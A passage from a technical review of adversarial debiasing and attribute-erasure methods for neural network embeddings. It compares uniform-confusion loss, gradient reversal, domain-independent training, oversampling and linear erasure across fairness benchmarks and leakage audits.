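Most of the gap may arise because the protected attribute changed from gender to age between those two papers. Of the 1,000 people in the standard dataset, 690 are men and 810 are over 25. Always guessing the larger group would score 69% for gender and, if the age groups divide at 25, 81% for age. Both reported figures are close to these scores, so neither is much use for measuring leakage.

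This also undermines the comparison with focal entropy. Klein and Nabi name gender as the protected attribute and report 70% for their own method, while six of the seven other methods in their table score between 79% and 81%. If those six figures are for age, the apparent ten-point advantage is just the difference between two majority rates.

### Systems with a different loss

Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026), in *FairEnc*, adapted CLIP, a pretrained model that links images and text, to detect glaucoma from pictures of the retina. They designed the system to hide race, gender, ethnicity and language at once. They call one part adversarial debiasing, but its formula is the negative of the attribute classifiers' cross-entropy, as in gradient reversal, and has no uniform target. FairEnc also penalises mutual information and rewrites the clinical notes with random demographic details, so its results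 cannot be attributed to the adversary alone.

Paul, Hadzic and colleagues (2020), in *TARA*, also reversed the cross-entropy, and added synthetic images of underrepresented groups. Reversal is likewise the standard choice in general-purpose software. The adversarial methods in two widely used open-source toolkits, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, follow a 2018 design by Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, in which the classifier moves against

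$$\nabla L_{\text{task}} - \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla L_{\text{adv}}} \nabla L_{\text{task}} - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{adv}} .$$

The middle term removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, so a step that improves the task cannot also help the adversary. The last term is ordinary gradient reversal. The adversary receives the classifier's output, not its embedding, which suits someone who wants fairer predictions but doesn't protect stored embeddings. Anyone who wants the uniform-confusion loss has to write it themselves.

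In *Learning Fair Representations through Uniformly Distributed Sensitive Attributes* (2022), Kenfack, Ramírez Rivera and colleagues kept the uniform target but dropped the adversary. They train their network to predict protected-attribute labels that are flipped at random half the time. With two groups, such labels are pure noise, and the expected cross-entropy equals the confusion loss. The weakness is that the classifier can reach uniform output just by ignoring the embedding, because each update changes the encoder and the attribute classifier together. Kenfack and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't extend to all future adversaries.

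| Work | Encoder's loss | Adversary's input | Attribute | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhar and colleagues | Uniform target, worst of several adversaries | New face descriptor | Gender | Attacker: 82% to 74% |
| Dinsdale and colleagues | Uniform target | First fully connected layer | Scanner | Classifier: 96% to 34% |
| Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei | Uniform target | Image embedding | Camera | AUC up in 18 of 25 tests |
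| Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei | Uniform target | Image embedding | Skin tone | AUC up in 5 of 5 tests |
| Klein and Nabi | Focal entropy | Target embedding | Identity | Attacker: 6.1% (plain entropy) to 0.7% |
| Paul and colleagues | Reversed cross-entropy | Final scores or the layer before | Skin tone | Accuracy gap: 10.5 to 0.5 points |
| Elhabebe and colleagues | Reversed cross-entropy | Image embedding | Race and three others | Gap in positive rates by race: 9.7 to 3.2 points |

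### Choices for an implementer

The adversary should take its input from a layer that all the information passes through to reach the output, as the U-Net results show. A late layer is usually better because fewer weights come after it that could relearn what the encoder removed. If the network already exists, an add-on like PASS takes the least work, but it protects privacy only if the owner also deletes the original descriptors.

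Dinsdale and colleagues updated the adversary once per batch, which raised the time per batch from 0.88 to 1.53 seconds. One update per batch is a reasonable starting point. A useful check is to periodically freeze the encoder and train a new adversary from scratch. If the new adversary does much better than the old one, the old one needs more updates, a restart, or additional adversaries alongside it.

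**Weight and warm-up.** Published weights for the confusion loss range from 0.01 in Tzeng and colleagues' work to 0.1 in JLU, with 0.03 in *Skin Deep Unlearning*. None can safely be reused in a different setup, because the right value depends on the scale of the task loss, the number of groups and the direction of the divergence. The warm-up is more consistent, as PASS, Dinsdale and colleagues, and Klein and Nabi all train the network on its task before removal begins.

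When a dataset lacks labels for the protected attribute, substitute labels may work if their errors are mostly random. Systematic errors are worse because they change what the encoder removes. For example, if the labels mistake dim lighting for dark skin, the encoder may remove information about lighting. Dhar and colleagues had no large dataset with skin-tone labels, so they trained on four racial categories instead. An attacker's accuracy at predicting skin tone fell only from 87.2% to 83.9%, perhaps partly because race and skin tone are not the same.

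Each extra attribute to be removed needs its own adversary and two more losses. Dinsdale and colleagues removed both sex and scanner, with no significant effect on the age estimates. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, the usual tenfold learning rate for adversaries seemed to make training unstable when there was more than one adversary. Removing the camera alone also worked better overall than removing any pair of attributes. Adding a gender adversary to PASS lowered the attacker's accuracy for skin tone further, to 79.2%.

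**Attributes that correlate with the task.** Dinsdale and colleagues tried to remove sex from an age estimator using data in which 80% of the younger people were female and 80% of the older people were male. Training collapsed after about five epochs. They solved this by applying the adversary and the confusion loss only to a subset with equal numbers of each sex at every age, and accuracy at predicting sex fell from 95% to 54%.

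If no such subset exists, the alternative is to hide the attribute only among examples with the same label. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, give the example of a camera that warns drivers of standing water. Photographs of flooded roads come from one test site, because collecting them in traffic is dangerous. Even a perfect detector that ignores the background would then produce outputs that correlate with location, so requiring full independence would penalise it, while requiring independence only within each label would not. One way to adapt the confusion loss is to give the adversary the true label as an extra input, as Paul and colleagues did with reversal. The weights that correct for group size must then be calculated separately for each label.

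## Does the task keep its accuracy?

In 2020, Wang and colleagues at Princeton compared the uniform-confusion loss with simpler ways of reducing bias. The loss lowered accuracy in all three settings for which they reported its accuracy. The method that did best on their main test leaves the protected attribute in the embedding. Most later comparisons also find that adversarial training does little for accuracy, but in a large 2026 benchmark it no longer performs worse than that method.

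### A benchmark where bias costs accuracy

The main test, CIFAR-10S, has 50,000 small training pictures of ten classes of object, 5,000 of each. Wang and colleagues converted some to grayscale so that five classes are 95% colour and the other five are 95% grayscale. Colour stands in for the protected attribute. The two domains, colour and grayscale, are the same size overall.

The test set contains every picture twice, once in colour and once in grayscale. Colour therefore gives no information about the class, and a network that learned to use it makes mistakes that lower its accuracy. On many real datasets, by contrast, a biased network can score well because the test data have the same bias as the training data.

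An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10S recognised 89.0% of the colour pictures. A network trained only on grayscale pictures recognised 93.0% of the same colour pictures, and one trained only on colour pictures recognised 95.1%.

Wang and colleagues also measured bias amplification. For each class, they counted the colour and grayscale pictures that the network assigned to it, took the larger count as a share of the total, and subtracted 0.5. If a network labels 600 colour and 400 grayscale pictures "ship", the value for ships is 0.10. The score is the average over the ten classes, and it is 0 if the network's predictions don't depend on colour.

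| Method | CIFAR-10S accuracy | CIFAR-10S bias | ImageNet variant accuracy | CelebA mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% | 0.074 | 79.4% | 74.7% |
| Uniform confusion | 83.8% | 0.101 | 74.1% | 71.9% |
| Gradient reversal with projection | 84.1% | 0.094 | 73.1% | not reported |
| Oversampling | 89.1% | 0.066 | 78.6% | 77.6% |
| Domain-independent classifiers | 92.0% | 0.004 | 83.5% | 76.3% |

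On CIFAR-10S the confusion loss cost 4.7 points of accuracy, and the network's predictions became more dependent on colour. The margins of error over five runs were 0.3 points for ordinary training and 1.1 for the confusion loss, so the drop is real. The difference between the two adversarial methods is well within the noise. (The text of the paper gives 83.4% for the confusion loss, but the 83.8% in its table fits the separate results for colour and grayscale.)

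Some of the drop may come from differences in training. Wang and colleagues trained the ordinary network for 200 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, but the adversarial ones for 500 epochs with the Adam optimiser. They do not report results for an ordinary network trained with Adam, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

Colour is an unusually simple attribute, so the researchers repeated the test with a subtler one. They replaced the grayscale pictures with shrunken photographs of similar objects from ImageNet, another image collection. The confusion loss lowered accuracy by 5.3 points.

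In the third setting, CelebA, the network had to detect attributes such as smiling while ignoring gender. On average, 80% of the faces with a given attribute were of one gender. Wang and colleagues used mean average precision, which measures how well a network ranks faces with an attribute above faces without it, averaged over 34 attributes. They weighted the faces so that men and women with each attribute counted equally, which penalises reliance on gender.

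The confusion loss lowered this score by 2.8 points. Careless tuning is unlikely to explain the drop, because Wang and colleagues chose the setting with the highest precision on separate validation data among those that made gender at least one point harder to predict. However, the CelebA figures do not come from repeated runs, so their margin of error is unknown.

### Why accuracy falls

Wang and colleagues argue that adversarial training blurs the boundaries between classes as well as the boundary between domains. In their t-SNE plots of the gradient-reversal version, colour and grayscale pictures overlap, as intended, but so do different kinds of object. They also note that the features of the network trained only on colour pictures separated colour from grayscale with 82% accuracy. If features that are good for recognising objects naturally separate the domains, preventing that separation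 should make the features worse.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The network trained only on grayscale pictures reached 93.0% on colour ones, so features learned without colour are good enough for the task. Converting every picture to grayscale before it enters the encoder would remove all the colour information and probably match or beat every method in the table.

A likelier cause is the skew in the training set. The class alone predicts the domain there with 95% accuracy, so the adversary could guess the domain by recognising the object even if the encoder discarded colour completely. The confusion loss would keep penalising the encoder until it also hid which set of five classes the picture came from, and this would blur the classes as the plots show. This is different from the unavoidable accuracy loss that occurs when groups really differ in the outcome, because the test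 set here has no such difference.

One way around this is to apply the confusion loss only to a balanced subset of the data, as Dinsdale and colleagues did with their brain scans. Another is to have the adversary work within each class separately. Wang and colleagues report neither variant, so their results are stronger evidence against the plain version of the loss than against the uniform target itself.

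### Separate classifiers on a shared encoder

Domain-independent training doesn't try to hide the attribute. On CIFAR-10S, it uses one encoder and two ten-way classifiers, one for colour pictures and one for grayscale. Each training picture updates the encoder and the classifier for its own domain. The colour classifier trains only on colour pictures, so the presence of colour can't help it tell one class from another.

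Each classifier still learns which classes are common in its domain. Suppose that ships are mostly in colour and cats mostly in grayscale. The colour classifier then trains on 4,750 ships and 250 cats, which raises its score for "ship" relative to "cat" by about $\ln(4750/250) = 2.94$. The grayscale classifier has the opposite imbalance, which lowers the relative score by the same amount. For a new picture $x$, the method adds the scores of the two classifiers for each class and picks the highest total:

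$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_d s(y, d, x),$$

where $s(y,d,x)$ is the score that the classifier for domain $d$ gives to class $y$. The two imbalances cancel, leaving the evidence from the picture.

Using only the classifier for the picture's own domain gave 88.9% accuracy, hardly better than ordinary training, because that classifier had learned five of its classes from 250 pictures each. Adding the scores across domains raised accuracy to 92.0% and removed the need to know a new picture's domain.

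On CelebA, domain-independent training improved performance on 24 of the 34 attributes, including every attribute with a skew above 80%. With less skew, the harm from giving each classifier fewer examples sometimes outweighed the benefit.

The method suits fairness and robustness but not privacy, because the embedding can still encode the attribute. It also needs an attribute label on every training image, whereas the confusion loss can use attribute labels from a separate dataset.

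### Oversampling

An even simpler alternative is to show the network rare combinations, such as grayscale ships, more often until all combinations are equally common. This gave the best result on CelebA, 77.6%, ahead of domain-independent training. It works well there because the dataset is large and only moderately skewed, so no picture has to be repeated very often.

When there are few rare examples, oversampling leads the network to memorise the repeated pictures. On the ImageNet variant, oversampling did slightly worse than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10S, its accuracy depended on data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the pictures so that the copies differ. Without augmentation, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 79.2%.

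Oversampling has also worked in medicine. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) compares methods for outlining the heart in magnetic resonance scans, where an ordinary network does worse on Black patients. Oversampling improved the results for Black patients, but neither weighting the examples nor group DRO, which trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss, improved them significantly. The comparison does not appear to include an adversarial method.

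### Why the 2018 experiments looked so different

Alvi and colleagues reported gains of 16 and 20 points from the same loss when they trained gender classifiers on faces with an extreme age skew. The two studies differ in too many ways for either to refute the other.

The gender classifiers had more room for improvement than the CIFAR-10S classifier. With ordinary training, they scored only 70% and 62%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10S, ordinary training already gave 88.5%, so no method could have gained 16 points there. Even a network trained entirely on colour pictures reached only 95.1% on colour ones.

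The strongest rival methods of 2020 could not have competed in the 2018 experiment, because age determined gender completely in its training sets. CIFAR-10S, by contrast, leaves 5% of each class as exceptions. Domain-independent training needs such exceptions. With one classifier per age group, the classifier for young faces would train only on women or only on men, and could not learn to tell them apart. Oversampling would have no exceptions to repeat. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2022) acknowledge this limit for resampling methods in general in *Bias Mimicking*.

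The confusion loss has the same problem, so much of its gain may have come from other faces that the adversary trained on.

Alvi and colleagues let unlearning change only the last two layers of an encoder pretrained on faces. Wang and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on CIFAR-10S, so the adversarial loss could interfere with even the simplest visual features. Pretraining alone does not prevent a drop in accuracy, since Wang and colleagues' CelebA network was pretrained on ImageNet and still lost accuracy. When Kim and colleagues repeated the 2018 experiment with a network pretrained on objects, the gains shrank to 1.2 and 0.1 points.

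**Number of classes.** An encoder that distorts the embedding to confuse the adversary can damage a task in more ways when the task has more classes. A two-class gender classifier has to separate only one pair of classes, while a ten-class classifier has to separate 45.

Differences in tuning are a weaker explanation. Wang and colleagues held out 10,000 training images to choose settings for CIFAR-10S, then retrained on the full training set. Alvi and colleagues used a fixed weight of 0.1 and reported no search over other values.

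Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time. With milder skew, though, the two studies largely agree. Alvi and colleagues' age estimator lost 0.8 points when they removed gender and 5 points when they removed three attributes.

### Later tests of the same loss

Qraitem and colleagues tested the uniform-confusion loss on two CelebA tasks, recognising smiles and black hair, after skewing the training data by gender. They measured accuracy on the groups that were rare in training, where a biased network does worst. The loss raised accuracy only slightly, from 84.3% to 84.7% for smiles and from 82.7% to 83.4% for black hair. Domain-independent training reached 91.3% and 86.6%, and simply weighting the rare groups more heavily in training reached 92.4% and 88.0%.

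The confusion loss did worse in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which compared 13 methods and ran each experiment ten times. Among the six methods that change the training procedure, the confusion loss had the lowest accuracy on every dataset. The table gives the average of the gaps between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates, so 0 would satisfy equalised odds. UTKFace is a collection of face images, and the task there was to predict gender.

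| Dataset and attribute | Uniform confusion | Domain-independent | Oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 0.337 | 0.141 | 0.315 |
| UTKFace, age | 0.560 | 0.448 | 0.414 |
| UTKFace, race | 0.222 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| CIFAR-10S, colour | 0.163 | 0.006 | 0.063 |

These results confirm the 2020 ranking, but the table of fairness results has no column for ordinary training, so it can't show whether the confusion loss made the networks less fair.

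Domain-independent training has its own weakness when exceptions are very rare. In *Marginal Debiased Network for Fair Visual Recognition*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read digits whose background colour matched the digit in most training images. Their adversarial method was Kim and colleagues' version of gradient reversal, not the confusion loss.

| Images that follow the pattern | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Domain-independent |
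|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 90.8% | 86.0% | 96.9% |
| 99.5% | 79.5% | 72.5% | 89.8% |
| 99.7% | 62.5% | 57.2% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 11.8% | 18.2% | 15.7% |

At 99.0% and 99.5%, the methods rank as they did in 2020. At 99.9%, the adversarial method is ahead of domain-independent training, but neither is useful, since guessing would score 10%. Wang, Deng and colleagues' method, which holds the network to a stricter standard on the exceptions, reached 74.3%.

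### Has the ranking held?

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 report mixed results. They mostly use other adversarial losses, so they test adversarial debiasing in general more than the uniform-confusion loss.

In *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025), adversarial debiasing lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points on three datasets. It also brought the ratio of the groups' positive rates close to 1, from 0.82 and 0.70 on two of them and from zero on the third. *FairContrast* (2025) reports that adversarial forgetting, another adversarial method, loses significant accuracy on tabular data, although that paper promotes a competing method.

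In image segmentation, the task of outlining objects, the result depends on the dataset. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studies training outlines that are systematically wrong for one group. Adversarial training brought little or no improvement on faces. On the PhC-U373 dataset, adversarial training left the smallest gap between groups on one of two measures of overlap with the true outline, but the methods differed less on this dataset than on faces.

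The choice of groups used for debiasing can matter as much as the choice of method. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) describe a chest X-ray model that diagnosed one sex more accurately than the other. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help, because the model was relying on chest drains and electrocardiogram wires, which were not equally common in men and women. The researchers trained 306 models to test four methods, including domain-independent training, with different groupings, and found that some groupings gave worse results than no debiasing.

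*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) is the broadest recent test. They tuned every method separately on seven image datasets, using more than 10,000 hours on A100 GPUs. Their adversarial method is the one by Madras and colleagues, which averages the adversary's errors within each group. Their "decoupled" method, for which they cite Wang and colleagues (2020), trains a classifier for each group and combines the predictions. The figures are accuracy, except for the two skin-lesion datasets, HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k, where they are AUC multiplied by 100.

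| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Decoupled | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| UTKFace | 92.8 | 93.2 | 91.7 | 92.7 |
| FairFace | 66.8 | 66.4 | 67.0 | 65.4 |
| Facet | 67.6 | 70.7 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| HAM10000 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 87.8 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 89.7 | 91.0 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| Waterbirds | 85.6 | 85.7 | 74.6 | 87.4 |

These results differ from the 2020 ranking. The adversarial method beat the decoupled classifiers on five of the seven datasets and ordinary training on four, though some margins were tiny. The decoupled classifiers beat ordinary training only on FairFace.

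The classifiers' failure on Waterbirds is surprising because that dataset resembles CIFAR-10S. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds when the background, water or land, can be misleading. Waterbirds has only 11,000 images, so each classifier may have had too few exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, to learn from. The method of combining the classifiers might also differ from the sum that worked so well in 2020.

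Tuning probably explains part of the change. Tan and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser affects both accuracy and fairness, and that many specialised methods do not reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary network. The 2020 comparison used different optimisers, which may therefore have affected its results. RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and uses no group labels, gave the most dependable improvement, raising accuracy or AUC on all seven datasets.

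The way Tan and colleagues chose models also protected accuracy. They preferred versions that did at least as well as ordinary training for both groups, and accepted a trade-off only if no version did. Even so, the adversarial method widened the accuracy or AUC gap between groups on five of the seven datasets, for example from 4.1 to 6.2 points on HAM10000. Some of the chosen models may have kept their accuracy because they removed little of the attribute.

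## Can the attribute still be recovered afterwards?

An attacker can often recover the attribute, even when the adversary appears to have failed completely. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg retrained their tweet encoders with an adversary and gradient reversal. The adversary's accuracy at predicting race soon fell to around 50%, which is chance on their balanced data, and stayed there. After 50 epochs, when the adversary scored 49.0%, they froze the encoder and trained an attacker on its embeddings. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and trained on the same tweets, but it predicted race with 56.0% accuracy.

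The other tasks and attributes gave similar results:

| Task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% to 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% to 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% to 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% to 72.5% |

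On 10,000 test tweets, random guessing would score within about one point of 50% accuracy 95% of the time, so chance does not explain any of these figures. They probably understate the leakage, because the attacker trained on embeddings of the same tweets the encoder had been trained to remove the attribute from. When the attacker trained on 166,000 new tweets, its accuracy for race in the sentiment task rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

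The leakage was also uneven. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment from ten random starts and trained an attacker each time. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets, and their shared prediction was right for 776 of those (82%). So an attacker with an average accuracy of 56% can still predict race fairly reliably for a minority of people.

### Attempts to strengthen the adversary

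Elazar and Goldberg widened the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. This did not help with race, but it reduced the attacker's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4% for gender, with 8,000 units, and from 57.3% to 54.3% for age, with only 500.

Raising the weight on the adversary's loss did not help with race either. At three times the default weight, the attacker's accuracy rose to 60.2%. At five times the default, the sentiment classifier's accuracy never got past 50%.

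Using five adversaries with different random starting weights worked slightly better than using one, lowering the attacker's accuracy for race to 54.8%. Two adversaries did worse than one, leaving it at 57.4%. Training became less stable as the ensemble grew. With five adversaries, main-task accuracy stayed at chance for the first five epochs, and with ten the network never learned the task. Restarting the adversary periodically, adding layers and adding dropout did not improve the results further.

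Elazar and Goldberg also tested two explanations for the leakage. The first was that the encoder and adversary had overfit, fully removing the attribute from the training tweets but not from new ones. If so, an attacker trained and tested only on training tweets would score 50%. They trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. Accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the encoder had not fully removed the attribute even from its own training data.

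The second explanation, rare words, can't account for most of the leakage. A word that seldom appears gets few updates, so its vector may keep information about who uses it, and the words in the consistently classified tweets were rarer than those in tweets that split the attackers evenly. But most of the leakage came from the recurrent network that combines the words. When Elazar and Goldberg combined the word vectors of a leaky encoder with the recurrent network of a better-protected one, the attacker scored 59.3%, compared with 67.8% for the opposite combination.

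### Does a uniform target do better?

Gradient reversal keeps raising the adversary's loss after the adversary reaches chance, so a uniform target might leak less. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues ran the closest test in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021). They used the same collections of tweets and, like Roy and Boddeti, trained their network to maximise the entropy of the adversary's output. The network was BERT, a pretrained language model, followed by two extra layers called a scrubber.

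After this training, a new attacker beat chance by 8.2 points for race, 4.7 for age and 0.8 for gender, compared with 31.2, 10.1 and 18.5 without the adversary. These reductions are much larger than Elazar and Goldberg's, but BERT also encoded much more about the writers to begin with, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Race remained more predictable than in Elazar and Goldberg's best result for the same task.

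Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also tried a term that lowers the probability the adversary assigns to the true group. They found it unsuitable for attributes with two groups, because the encoder learned to make the adversary predict the other group. A new attacker could still recover the attribute, as expected from the argument for a uniform target.

For the object classifiers in their 2020 benchmark, Wang and colleagues report that a linear classifier could tell colour pictures from grey ones with 99.0% accuracy before adversarial training and 78.2% after it. Guessing would give 50%. They present the drop as confirmation that the training worked. But the linear classifier kept more than half of its advantage over guessing, and a more powerful classifier might recover more.

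The paper does not specify whether the 78.2% is for the uniform-confusion loss or for gradient reversal, or which images the linear classifier used. If it used the skewed training images, recognising the object would itself help to predict the colour. PASS is clearer evidence about the confusion loss. Under its best training schedule, a new attacker still reached 73.7% for gender.

### Why a confused adversary proves little

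A confused adversary shows only that one classifier fails to predict the attribute at one point in training. The attribute has been removed only if every classifier fails, including the best possible one. But the encoder learns only from the current adversary's loss, which can rise while the best classifier's loss stays the same.

The adversary's loss can be higher than the attacker's because the adversary is too simple, has too little data or is out of date. In Elazar and Goldberg's main experiment, the two had the same architecture and data, so the remaining explanation is how they were trained. The attacker learned from fixed embeddings, while the adversary learned from embeddings that changed at every step in the direction that made its current weights less useful.

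A uniform target doesn't solve this, because the encoder stops removing information once the adversary outputs 0.5 for everyone, as in the earlier example with two points and an unused coordinate. So it also matters whether the accuracies in the 2018 table came from the adversaries used in training or from new attackers.

### Audits from 2026

The problem persists in recent work. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained networks to estimate the ages of mice from gene activity. They used gradient reversal to hide each animal's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the study that supplied the sample. They updated the adversary five times for every two updates the encoder received from the adversarial loss, and the adversary's own loss rose and levelled off, as intended. Yet logistic regression,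 a linear classifier, could still recover considerable information about the attributes afterwards. Its accuracy generally fell as the adversarial weight increased, but not steadily.

The researchers suggest that the adversary may have had too little capacity, or that some attributes correlated with age. Capacity seems unlikely to be the main reason, because their multi-layer adversary had more of it than logistic regression does. Correlation is more plausible, since if two studies used mice of different ages, any embedding that predicts age also reveals something about the study.

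Another audit, *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), examined the vectors that a company exports from a language model to store or pass to other software. The researchers fine-tuned a 2024 Llama model with 8 billion parameters to summarise hospital stays. The model computes a vector for every token, or piece of text, in the patient's notes. A hospital might keep the last token's vector, or the average over all tokens, to search or monitor records.

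Liu and colleagues applied gradient reversal to the last-token vector. A linear attacker then predicted the patient's recorded race, one of five equally common groups, with 20.3% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The attacker scored about 32% when it used the average vector, which the adversary had not received, the same as for the original model. In a separate test, gender also remained highly predictable from the average vector. When the researchers applied the adversary to the average vector instead, the lowest accuracy for race was still 30.8%.

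Even the result for the last-token vector is fragile. Fine-tuning without gradient reversal gave 23.0%, so there were only three points to remove. After 800 more training steps, the debiased model returned to 22.7%. Raising the adversarial weight from 0.02 to 0.50 gave 22.8% and roughly halved the main score for summary quality. The summaries also carried information about race. A classifier predicted race from them with 29.9% accuracy, about the same as from doctors' summaries.

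### Adversaries that differ from one another

Adversaries in an ensemble may all learn to use the same information. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, discourage this with a penalty on similar hidden layers:

$$L_{\text{diff}} = \lambda \sum_{i \ne j} \left\lVert H_i^{\top} H_j \right\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $H_i$ contains the hidden-layer outputs of adversary $i$ and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when the outputs of every pair are orthogonal.

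In a test on tweets in which race correlated with sentiment, three diverse adversaries reduced the gap between the groups' true-positive rates from 31.8 to 8.4 points, while an ordinary ensemble reduced it to 12.0. Results also varied less between runs, and accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.5%.

However, a linear attacker could still predict race from the last hidden layer with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 85.6% without debiasing. Diverse adversaries therefore made the predictions fairer but gave no meaningful privacy, and they offer no guarantee against any attacker.

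Han and colleagues partly blame the pretrained encoder, which they kept frozen beneath two trainable layers. The learning rates may also have contributed. Han and colleagues trained their adversaries at a tenth of the main model's rate, whereas Alvi and colleagues trained theirs at ten times the encoder's rate.

### Linear erasure

Linear erasure replaces adversarial training with a formula. *LEACE* (2023) takes a finished embedding and makes its covariance with the attribute zero while changing the embedding as little as possible. With two groups, this means giving both the same average embedding. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes the operation as

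$$r(z) = z - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (z - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average embedding and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix. Reading from the right, $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ rescales the embedding so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The projection $P$ then keeps only the direction in which the group averages differ, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes that direction. With two groups there is at most one to remove, even if the embedding has 4,096 numbers.

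When the owner knows everyone's group, the oracle version of LEACE can change the embeddings even less, by shifting each group's embeddings by a constant so that the group averages coincide. The standard version needs group labels only to fit the formula and can then process the embeddings of people whose group is unknown.

The guarantee covers every linear classifier trained with a convex loss, such as cross-entropy. A linear classifier computes a score $w \cdot z + b$. If the groups have the same average embedding, they also have the same average score, $c$. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every score with $c$ cannot increase the average loss in either group. So no linear classifier can have a lower loss than one that ignores the embedding.

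This guarantee applies to loss and does not extend to accuracy. Suppose a linear score is 0 for every woman, 1 for three-quarters of the men and −3 for the other men. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from the score. But a rule that labels everyone above 0.5 a man and everyone else a woman is correct for all the women and three-quarters of the men. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise warns that when the averages are equal, some linear scores may still be informative on a test that measures how well they rank people.

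LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear attackers, which is why Öztürk and colleagues' nonlinear attacker still reached 96% after LEACE was applied. *FairSplit* (2026) reports a similar difference between linear and nonlinear attackers for a method that divides an embedding into a "fair" part and a sensitive part. On frozen CLIP features, a linear attacker predicted the attribute from the fair part with 50% to 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. An attacker with two hidden layers recovered the attribute in every setting.

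### Kernel methods

Kernel methods extend linear erasure to nonlinear features, such as products of the embedding's coordinates. A function called a kernel determines which features they use. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) hid gender reasonably well from attackers that used the same kernel as the eraser, but other nonlinear attackers could still recover it. Protection against one kernel may not even cover simpler ones, since a linear kernel's features are not a proper subset of a quadratic kernel's.

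Another approach calculates the best encoder directly. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, look for an embedding that depends strongly on the task label and weakly on the protected attribute. They measure dependence on the attribute as

$$\mathrm{Dep}(Z, A) = \sum_j \sum_{\beta} \mathrm{Cov}^2\bigl(Z_j, \beta(A)\bigr),$$

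where $Z_j$ is one coordinate of the embedding and $\beta$ runs over a set of functions of the attribute. The solution has a closed form and is the global optimum for the chosen family of encoders, so it avoids the instability of adversarial training.

The guarantee is only as strong as this measure, which transforms the attribute but not the embedding. With two groups, every function of the attribute is equivalent to a linear one, so the measure is zero whenever the groups have the same average embedding, which is the same condition as in LEACE. A coordinate that is equally often $+1$ and $-1$ for women, and equally often $+2$ and $-2$ for men, would meet this condition and still reveal everyone's gender. The paper's claim to capture all kinds of dependence relies on the assumption that low-dimensional projections of the data are approximately normal.

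Akbari and colleagues also target nonlinear dependence in the embedding, using an iterative method that they report withstands nonlinear attackers across several datasets and language models. Their results are good evidence about the attackers they tested but do not rule out others. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* derives a guarantee against all nonlinear attackers, provided that training actually achieves independence. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the general problem as largely open.

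### Certificates and confidence bounds

A certificate sets an upper limit on what any attacker can achieve. For two groups, the limit depends on the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}$, between their distributions of embeddings. This is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. No attacker can have a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two groups, above

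$$\frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}}{2} .$$

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports an upper limit on how well any attacker can recover the attribute from the representations of fair normalizing flows, which are invertible encoders designed so that this limit can be calculated. On Adult census records, the limit after removal was 0.55. A trained adversary also reached 0.55, so a stronger attacker could hardly have done better. The limit's reliability depends on how well the model estimates the distribution of its inputs.

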